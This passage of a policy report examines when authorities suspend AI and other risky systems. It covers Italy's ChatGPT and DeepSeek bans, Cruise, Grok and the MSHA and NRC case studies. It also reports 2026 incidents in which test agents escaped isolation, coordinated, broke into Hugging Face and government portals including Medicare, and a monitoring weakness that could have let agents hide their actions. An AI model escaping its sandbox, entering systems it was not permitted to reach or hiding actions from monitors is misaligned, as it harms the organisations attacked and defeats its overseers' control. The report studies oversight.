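The Garante had less success once the service was back. OpenAI ran the publicity campaign without first agreeing its contents with the Garante, which complained but didn't renew the ban. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision in March 2026. Ireland's authority had become the lead regulator in February 2024, when it recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed over the case. The court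 didn't consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine in Europe and none that has survived.

The emergency order achieved more than the ordinary proceedings that followed. It brought changes within a month, while the fine took 19 months to impose and a court overturned it. According to the judgment, the GDPR still allows any national authority concerned to adopt provisional measures in an urgent case, even when another country's authority leads.

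### What the Italian ban cost

The ban was sudden and covered one country, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time, which probably explains part of the recovery.

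The same two economists found more mixed effects in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered the daily output of more than 36,000 GitHub users. During the ban, less experienced users in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The 50 per cent fall is therefore a poor estimate of how much productivity the average programmer lost.

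Investors seem to have expected larger losses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu and colleagues, 2023) found that during the ban, returns were about 9 per cent lower for Italian companies more exposed to generative AI than for less exposed ones. But share prices also reflect fears of further government action, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of losing ChatGPT for four weeks.

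All three studies probably understate the harm a similar ban would do now, because ChatGPT was four months old when Italy blocked it and few businesses had built products on it.

Evasion can affect whether a suspension is worth its cost. In the earlier example, a suspension that cost $2 billion and averted $80 billion of harm was justified if the chance of disaster exceeded 2.5 per cent. If half the users evade the suspension, its cost and the harm it averts both halve, to $1 billion and $40 billion, so the threshold doesn't change. If the time people spend finding workarounds costs another $200 million, the threshold rises to 3 per cent. It would rise further if the most dangerous users were also the most determined to evade the suspension.

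### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service for information, and on 30 January it banned them from processing Italians' data. The companies had replied that they had never entered the Italian market, that European law didn't apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. In its press notice, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Garante called this reply wholly insufficient.

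The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists breaches that an official could find by reading the companies' website and their reply. The privacy policy was only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data, and said the data were stored in China. The companies had also named no representative in the EU. The order appears to have been written in haste, since it dates the privacy policy to December 2025, more than ten months after the order was signed, and calls the ban "definitive" while also describing it as urgent and pending an investigation.

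The order set no end date and no conditions for restoring the service. It was also harder to enforce than the ChatGPT ban. Registered users could still log in through the website when the Garante checked on 30 January, and a company that denies a law applies to it may not obey an order made under that law.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent DeepSeek questions about its data practices and concluded that fixing the problems would take a considerable time. It then recommended, but did not order, a temporary suspension, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. DeepSeek agreed and new downloads stopped on the evening of 15 February, though existing users could keep using the app. The commission knew by then that the app was communicating with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, but an official told The Korea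 Times (2025) that the commission had not yet established what data had been sent, or how much.

According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the investigation found in April that DeepSeek had been sending what users typed to Volcano, a ByteDance affiliate whose cloud services it used, and had stopped on 10 April. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the transferred text, secure a legal basis for sending data abroad and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Such recommendations are not binding, but one that a company accepts within ten days has the force of a correction order, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek accepted them in part, and downloads resumed on 28 April after a suspension of about ten weeks.

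The Korean commission had been more lenient with other companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* (2025) reports that its earlier inspection of six major AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, took about five months. ChatGPT stayed available in Korea throughout. The difference may be due to DeepSeek's transfers to ByteDance, and also to DeepSeek being Chinese and new to Korea.

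### Cruise in California

The Cruise case is the only one in this section in which the authority stopped a domestic company and which began with a physical injury. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. The two main reasons it gave, in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the full order, described in Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023), the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise disputed this and said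 it had shown officials the whole video. If the DMV was right, the 22 days between the collision and the suspension overstate its delay, because for some of that time it did not know about the dragging, the most important fact.

Under one of the rules the DMV cited, the department "shall immediately suspend or revoke" a testing permit when safety requires it. Officials keep most of their discretion despite the mandatory wording, because the rule applies only once they have decided that an immediate suspension is necessary.

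Before the October suspension, the DMV had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after an incident involving a fire engine, according to InsideEVs. The suspension went further but was still partial, since Cruise could go on testing with a safety driver behind the wheel. It had no fixed length. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to reapply for its permits, and the company had five days to challenge the decision, the Times of San Diego reported.

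The DMV issued its own permits for driverless taxis, so it was able to suspend Cruise's without the agreement of the state's utilities commission, which also regulates the taxis. The commission had allowed them to expand without limit in San Francisco, a decision the city wanted reversed, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

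Cruise's driverless taxis never returned to California after the suspension. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The suspension was probably one of several causes, but an official considering a similar order would remember that the company didn't recover.

### Grok in Asia and Europe

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Regulators in several countries faced this product at the same time, with much the same evidence.

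Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it a day later, after sending two notices to X and its sister company xAI. The companies had responded mainly by citing tools that let users report images, but the regulator wanted safeguards that would prevent the images. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added such safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February, on the condition that X keep its written commitments.

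Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. British law also lets Ofcom ask a court to have a service blocked, but that is a further step beyond the investigation. The European Commission told X to preserve its documents about Grok on 8 January and opened formal proceedings on 26 January. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allowed the Commission to order interim measures if it found an urgent risk of serious damage to users, but that month it chose to investigate instead.

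In mid-January, X restricted the editing of pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The change came within days of both the Asian blocks and Ofcom's announcement, so it is hard to tell which of them caused it, or whether bad publicity would have been enough. If Ofcom's threat caused it, Britain got much of the benefit of a block without the drawbacks. But Ofcom's procedure was slower, and people were harmed by the misuse of their pictures in the meantime.

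### Why these authorities acted

| Case | Legal basis | Time to the stop | Length of the stop | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection | 10 days from the fault | About 4 weeks | Seven conditions with a deadline |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Data protection | 2 days from the first questions | No end date | None stated |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Data protection (a recommendation) | About 2 weeks from the first questions | About 10 weeks, new downloads only | Changes to data practices |
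| Cruise, California | Vehicle permits | 22 days from the collision | No end date | A new application to the DMV |
| Grok, Indonesia | Online content | About 2 weeks from the first images | About 3 weeks | Written commitments |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications | 8 days from the first notice | 12 days | Safeguards against such images |

All five authorities had a mandate before the case arose, so nobody had to argue about who was in charge of AI. They also acted on kinds of wrongdoing they already knew how to recognise. The Garante could see that a privacy policy was missing or incomplete without estimating the chance of a future disaster. A Cruise car had already injured someone, and Grok's images were public. In the terms of the blame formula, later evidence was therefore likely to vindicate the decision.

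However, a mandate and a familiar breach weren't enough to produce a suspension. In March 2023 every data protection authority in the EU had the same power over ChatGPT as the Garante and access to the same news, and OpenAI was equally foreign to all of them. Several opened proceedings, but only Italy ordered a suspension. The reason must lie in the Garante itself, perhaps in its leaders' views or in the rule that let its president sign alone.

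Five of the six stops were aimed at foreign companies. Foreign companies run most of the chatbots that Italians, Koreans, Indonesians and Malaysians use, so one would expect a high share of foreign targets even from an unbiased regulator. Officials should also find it easier to stop a foreign company, since the jobs and tax revenue at risk are mostly abroad and the company has less influence in the local legislature.

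An easy route to restoring service probably made some suspensions more acceptable, but it can't fully explain why officials ordered them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set its conditions for restoring ChatGPT 12 days after the ban, when it already knew that OpenAI would cooperate. Its ban on DeepSeek offered no route to restoring service.

The evidence here runs against the theory of blame avoidance, which holds that officials expect little credit for acting. Garante Privacy (2026) opens an account of its work in 2025 with the DeepSeek ban. In South Korea, the suspension featured in the final review of a national competition for proactive administration, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. Regulators who publicise a suspension like this evidently aren't embarrassed by it. They might have felt differently about suspending a company that was popular at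 home.

### What this says about stopping a frontier developer

The Italian and Asian cases are weak evidence about orders against a domestic frontier developer. Blocking ChatGPT in Italy left the model, its training and nearly all of its customers unaffected. A government that suspends its own leading developer's model may cut off users worldwide, set back an industry it wants to promote, and face a company with many employees and lobbyists in its own capital. It would also often have to act on a technical forecast that officials cannot verify by reading a website, such as a finding that a model could help someone build a weapon.

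Cruise is a closer parallel, because the DMV stopped an American company on safety grounds in the state where it was based. The order to Anthropic shows that the federal government can do the same to a frontier developer, and faster. But the DMV acted after an injury, and it could easily stop the cars because Cruise needed a permit to run them. American frontier developers don't need a permit to train or sell a model, so an official who wants to stop one has no permit to suspend and must justify a new restriction.

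## AI incidents that no authority stopped

Cases in which nobody intervened are harder to count than suspensions, which regulators announce. Perez made the broadest attempt to count them and found no stop in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained. How badly that reflects on regulators depends on what he counted as a stop and who could have ordered one.

### How Perez counted

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit organisation's public catalogue of reports of harm or near harm that would not have happened without an AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For every incident, each model received a summary and up to eight reports, but not the other model's answers.

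The models classified whether the AI system was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. If nothing stopped the system, the models labeled a stop as available but unused, possible but missing something, or infeasible even in principle. The missing element could be technology that had not yet been built, or the legal authority to use existing technology.

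Perez finalized these questions before the coding began. He registered his rules for settling disagreements only after both models had finished and he had looked at a preview of 200 incidents, but before he applied the rules to the whole set.

The models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in 80 per cent of incidents. Chance could account for much of this, because two coders who each answered "no stop" at random 80 per cent of the time would agree in at least 64 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' answers about whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five.

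Nevertheless, coding errors seem unlikely to change the 80 per cent figure much. Both models coded 677 incidents identically, and no authority stopped 82.6 per cent of those. If Perez had settled the disputed cases the other way, the overall figure would have risen to about 86 per cent.

A bigger problem is that, under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. In 2016, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident is still coded as having no stop. The rule is also hard to apply consistently, since Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after a car had killed a pedestrian, does count. Many harms are over in seconds, before any official could hear of them, so the 80 per cent figure overstates how often an authority missed a chance to intervene.

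### Who stopped the rest, and what was missing

The system was stopped in 241 of the 1,213 incidents. The company chose to stop it in 76 of these, an agency or government ordered the stop in 58, a court ordered it in 41, a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34, and an automatic technical mechanism stopped it in 32. Agencies, governments and courts therefore stopped the system in 8 per cent of all incidents.

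Of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez classed 340 as cases in which a stop was available but nobody used it. This is the closest his study comes to a count of non-use, but it is too high. He counted a stop as available if anybody could have activated it, including the company that ran the system. The models also disagreed in 273 cases about whether a stop was available or merely possible, and Perez put these cases in the "available" group when no other rule settled the matter. He chose this rule because it worked against his own argument that the means of stopping are usually missing, but it also inflates the count of non-use.

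In the other 632 incidents, something was missing. Perez did not class a single incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

| Incidents with a missing element | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
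| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The missing element was legal authority in 80 per cent of these cases, but this result depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because he thought victims mainly lacked a right to have the content removed. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thinks the real obstacle is a lack of reliable technology for screening such content could reclassify all 249, which would reduce the legal share to 41 per cent. When Perez reclassified only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, the share fell to 68 per cent.

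The figures for agents come from few cases, most of which involve vehicles and robots. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents. Somebody stopped the system in 32 per cent of incidents involving agents, compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic tools, but Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because such machines are more dangerous. His judgements about autonomy are also among the least reliable in the study.

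The database also over-represents harms that the public can see, such as deepfakes. When an agent enters another organisation's computers during a private test, nobody can report it until the developer or the victim notices and makes it public. Several such intrusions became public in the months after Perez's data end.

### Agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. According to the investigations Perez cites, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Investigators from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test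 was scored.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the company found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' live systems from test environments that should have been sealed off.

The Australian case took the longest to emerge. On 18 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics in a portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its training records, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a publicly listed address. OpenAI says the model did not reach any personal health records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's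 agents entered at least five federal and state government websites. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the email.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was still searching its records for others in October. The search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. A regulator has little chance of finding out on its own what a developer's agents did if the developer needs that much effort to do so.

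### What officials did

The European Commission was the most explicit about its powers. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside testing and monitoring, and had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

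On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described the EU as already investigating the two companies, but according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen spoke in November of investigations only as a possible next step.

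Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, according to *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026). California's attorney general opened an investigation that month and then subpoenaed the company, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was reportedly stepping up an inquiry into several developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The subpoena compels OpenAI only to disclose information. The FTC has ordered companies to delete models before. In 2021, for example, it made the photo company Everalbum destroy models built with facial data collected without proper consent. But it issued that order in an ordinary case about past conduct, and Perez notes that compliance depended on the company's own sworn statement.

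The White House relied on its voluntary accord. On 3 December, officials met the six companies that had signed it, and they agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

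Australia set up a task force and began examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. It is also considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome such a duty. Altman declined to appear at the hearing on 6 October and sent Kwon, who apologised.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any authority compelling OpenAI or Anthropic to stop a model, a test or a training run because of these incidents, though an unpublished order is possible. Bills in Congress that would create a power to suspend or shut down AI systems had not become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*.

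### What the companies stopped themselves

OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In September, another of its research models gained limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The second pause also covered internal use of those models and ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

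Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

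Most authorities could not have ordered pauses this broad, because few existing powers cover training or a company's internal use of a model. OpenAI halted both within days of an incident, without a hearing or a dispute over jurisdiction.

But OpenAI also decided when its pauses would end. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic's models came back online in June and July after the government agreed to lift its restrictions.

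There is little evidence that the companies paused because they expected an order, which would mean that the authorities' powers may have had an effect without being used. OpenAI's August pause came before the Commission's spokesman raised the possibility of a recall, and its September pause followed a new incident. No official is publicly known to have demanded either pause. OpenAI did know what had happened to Anthropic in June, and several inquiries were under way by September, so fear of intervention may have contributed. But OpenAI also had other reasons to pause, since a company whose agents break into other firms' computers risks lawsuits and lost customers.

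Anthropic and OpenAI now argue that voluntary pauses are not enough. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November their leaders cited their own decisions to halt testing and releases while calling for stricter rules. Amodei wants a regulator to be able to ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. A binding rule would also apply to competitors, so the proposal may serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as public safety.

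### Did any authority hold back?

Hugging Face had ended the July intrusion before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were behind it, so no authority could have stopped it by giving OpenAI an order. An order could at most have prevented a repetition, and in July the Commission could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models. A letter like the one the US Commerce Department sent to Anthropic in June would not have prevented OpenAI's American staff from running the same test again. On the public evidence, the main reasons no authority intervened were that OpenAI's role became known too late and that authorities lacked the necessary power.

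The Medicare breach is a still clearer example, because the government did not know about it for 84 days. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find the breach, depending on when in August it did so, and then waited between 10 and 40 days before sending its email. A reporting duty would shorten only the second delay, because a company cannot report a breach it hasn't noticed, and noticing depends on monitoring. OpenAI now monitors its training models in real time, and it reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Australia also had no binding AI statute as of July, as Perez notes, so even after an immediate warning, officials would have had to look for a power to use.

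Anthropic's three cases were also over by the time the company found them. It is still surprising that no order is known to have followed, because in June the government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline over a jailbreak that was not known to have harmed anybody. Timing is the most likely explanation. In June an outside company warned officials about a fault that users could still exploit, whereas this time the developer itself described events that had ended. The contrast is also weak evidence against the theory that the government was looking for pretexts to punish Anthropic. The disclosures would have provided one, but an order against Anthropic alone would have been hard to defend after OpenAI's larger incident.

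US officials had more reason to act after OpenAI's second escape in September, because the August pause had evidently not solved the problem. They may have considered the company's new pause sufficient, but there is no published assessment to that effect. The administration also has some control over whether it has a suitable power. It has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards, and if it does not ask Congress for such a power, it will not have to decide whether to use it.

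The Commission is the most likely example of an authority that could have intervened but didn't, because it has had enforcement powers since 2 August and knew about the incidents. Some lawyers argue that those powers don't cover the incidents because the AI Act doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the Act does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Even if the official is right, withdrawing a model from the market wouldn't affect one that the developer has never released. The Commission would have to show that a model on sale posed a similar risk, or request safeguards after an evaluation.

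The Commission seems more likely to be preparing a case than avoiding a decision. The second of its two rounds of requests for information asked which incidents had occurred in Europe, which it needs to know before it can defend its reading of the law. Repeated requests with no date for a decision can still be a sign of avoidance, and that suspicion would be stronger if the companies answered in full and the Commission then neither evaluated a model nor explained why not.

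## Official inquiries into safety regulators that held back

Outsiders can't yet tell whether the European Commission is preparing a case against OpenAI and Anthropic or avoiding a decision, because the evidence is in its files. In older fields, disasters and near-disasters have led investigators to examine such files. US inspectors general, who audit a government agency from within, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, can read orders that officials never sent and ask the officials why. They and congressional committees have reconstructed how four American safety regulators came to leave a severe power unused or use it late.

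### The mine regulator's unused power

The Mine Act of 1977 gave the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) a power to deal with operators who fix each violation and then commit the same one again. Once MSHA notifies a mine that it has a pattern of serious violations, inspectors who find another must order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes it. A mine with a poor record could therefore face repeated stoppages. The rule applies until a complete inspection of the mine finds no serious violations.

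The Act says that an operator with such a pattern "shall" receive a notice, but it left the Department of Labor to decide what counts as a pattern. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) reports that MSHA took almost 13 years to produce a rule. The rule, finished in 1990, contained two limits that Congress hadn't asked for. MSHA would count only violations that had become final, after any appeal, and it would warn an operator of a "potential" pattern before issuing a notice. Some critics predicted that operators would contest every serious violation to delay the count. MSHA replied that such an extraordinary sanction required clear notice. For nearly 17 years, its district offices screened mines by their own methods and never issued a notice. Most district managers later said that their records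 from the period had been discarded under the agency's retention policy.

After fatal accidents at three mines in early 2006, MSHA wrote a computer program to identify the worst offenders. It ran the program five times between 2007 and 2009.

| Stage | Mines |
|---|---|
| The program flagged the mine | 89 |
| MSHA warned the operator of a potential pattern | 68 |
| The district manager recommended a notice | 9 |
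| MSHA issued a notice | 1 |
| MSHA enforced the notice | 0 |

Some of the reasons for sparing the last nine mines were reasonable. At three of them, the independent commission that hears mining appeals had altered some of the violations, in one case after MSHA had issued its only notice. At three others, the department's lawyers expected a challenge, reviewed the violations with officials and had some of them downgraded. The new owner of another mine got more time. A senior administrator spared the other two because of factors such as better training.

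The treatment of ten coal mines that never received a warning is harder to defend. Headquarters had let each field office put forward only one mine in one round and two in the next, regardless of how dangerous the mines were. It set this cap because monitoring the mines took so much staff time.

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) then discovered that a programming error had kept the mine off its most recent list of mines to warn. The error attracted a lot of attention, but without it the mine would only have received a warning letter, and MSHA had not gone on to sanction any of the 68 mines it had warned.

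A delay at MSHA's laboratory may have mattered more. Operators spread powdered limestone in coal mines to stop coal dust from exploding. An inspector took dust samples at Upper Big Branch on 15 March, but the laboratory first lent them to a research project and finished its own tests on 7 April, two days after the explosion. MSHA cited the mine for a serious violation the following week. In 2010 the auditors had no evidence that coal dust had contributed to the accident, but a year later MSHA concluded that flagrant safety violations had contributed to a coal dust explosion, according to Courthouse News.

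The warnings may not have caused most of the improvement at the mines that received them. To avoid a notice, a warned mine had to cut its rate of serious violations by 30 per cent or bring it down to the national average, and 59 of the 68 avoided a recommendation. But eight of the ten mines that escaped a warning because of the cap also improved. Mines chosen for two unusually bad years will tend to have better records afterwards whatever the regulator does. The comparison is rough, because ten mines is a very small sample and any fall in their rate counted as an improvement.

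### What changed after the explosion

In April 2011, MSHA put two coal mines on notice, one in Kentucky and one in West Virginia, the first such notices to take effect. In January 2013 it published a new rule that removed both of its self-imposed limits, so it could count violations still under appeal and no longer had to warn the operator first. That October it sent notices to at least three more coal mines.

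MSHA had therefore enforced no notices in the 32 years before the explosion, two in the three years between the explosion and the new rule taking effect, and at least three in the seven months after that. These numbers are too small to show how much the rule contributed. MSHA issued the two notices of 2011 under the old rule, so the old wording had made the power slow and awkward to use but not unusable. The explosion and the pressure from Congress had given officials a stronger reason to use it.

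The new rule also made false alarms more likely, because an operator can now suffer stoppages over violations that a judge later cancels. Errors were already possible under the old program, which could count citations that MSHA had withdrawn or that belonged to a mine's previous owner. When the auditors ran the original and a corrected version on the same data, the original missed five mines that belonged on the list and included one that didn't.

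MSHA often used its other enforcement powers. It issued more than 700,000 violations between January 2013 and September 2019, or roughly 100,000 a year, according to Safety+Health's *DOL OIG finds ‘significant weaknesses’ in MSHA’s violations process*. Its inspectors also routinely issue imminent-danger orders, which require everyone to leave part of a mine at once. Under the Mine Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger "shall" issue such an order, the same word the Act uses for pattern notices.

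The difference lies in what officials must do before the duty applies. An inspector who sees a loose roof can order people out from under it without anyone's approval, and the order ends when the danger does. A pattern notice labeled the whole mine a repeat offender, and it required two years of data, a district manager's recommendation, and review by headquarters and lawyers. Someone could stop the process at any of these steps without breaching a duty.

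### The shutdown order that the nuclear regulator drafted

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came much closer to using its shutdown power in 2001. It can order a reactor to shut down if the plant is violating its licence conditions and poses an undue risk to the public. That year the NRC learned of cracked tubes in the lid of a reactor in South Carolina. On 3 August it asked the operators of similar plants to inspect their lids by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling at the end of the following March.

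GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes what the NRC knew about Davis-Besse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In mid-September, NRC staff concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles. On 21 November the commissioners received a draft shutdown order. It was 19 pages long and marked "Effective Immediately", according to the index of NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0229* (2002).

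About a week later, officials told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day the company offered to run the reactor 7 degrees Fahrenheit cooler, to assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a tube broke loose, and to shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days. One of its officials later called the measures "window dressing". The NRC also learned that the assigned operator would have other duties.

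The NRC did not put its reasons in writing until early December 2002, a year after the decision. Later that month, its inspector general concluded that the agency had acted largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it appeared to have informally begun to require absolute proof of danger. In a published rebuttal, NRC (2003), the commissioners accepted one of his five findings in part and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". They said the relevant experts had agreed unanimously that running the reactor for seven more weeks raised no significant safety concern. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the financial motive.

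Only a shutdown could prove that the lid was leaking, so demanding that proof before ordering a shutdown was circular. Staff acknowledged that they couldn't base an order on a violation without a confirmed leak, so they had based the draft on a potentially hazardous condition, which required no such proof. The demand for proof therefore doesn't explain why they then gave up the order.

The director of reactor regulation reportedly told the inspector general that he never intended to issue the draft order, because he lacked a legal basis. The commissioners replied that no senior colleague remembered him saying so, and that the order would certainly have gone out if FirstEnergy had failed to justify a delay. The draft is therefore not clear evidence that officials were ready to issue the order. On either account, the threat of an order brought the shutdown forward by six weeks, even if it was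 a bluff, as the director's reported account implies.

The NRC put the chance that a cracked tube would cause a serious loss of coolant at about 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the reactor core at about 1 in 370. Multiplied together, these give a chance of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 a year. For the seven extra weeks, the agency calculated a chance of about 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit in its guidance on temporarily relaxing a plant's safety requirements. Officials answered that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants.

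Under the public-interest test used earlier, a risk above the agency's limit could still be worth taking. Suppose that core damage would cost $100 billion and a seven-week shutdown $20 million. The shutdown would then be justified only if the chance of core damage exceeded 1 in 5,000, which is 40 times the NRC's estimate. The decision depended on whether the estimate could be 40 times too low. GAO's expert consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. They also criticised it for ignoring a second danger, which was that boric acid in leaking reactor coolant can corrode steel.

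That danger turned out to be the serious one when, on 7 March 2002, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid. Acid had eaten through the six-inch steel down to a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had bulged and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The lining held, but Davis-Besse stayed offline for two years.

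The commissioners said that judging the decision by corrosion nobody knew about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". They had a point, since the cracks were no worse than staff had predicted and the cavity had probably been growing for several years. The agency made its worst mistakes earlier, when its inspectors saw acid deposits and clogged air monitors without recognising what they meant, and when it inspected the plant less because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer.

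But a shutdown in December would also have exposed the cavity about two months sooner, although nobody was looking for one. Stopping a machine can reveal unsuspected faults, a benefit that an estimate of the known danger leaves out. The NRC still had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, and GAO recommended that it write some. The NRC disagreed with that recommendation and, in its response to the draft report (NRC 2004), complained that GAO's account was unbalanced.

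### Flint's water

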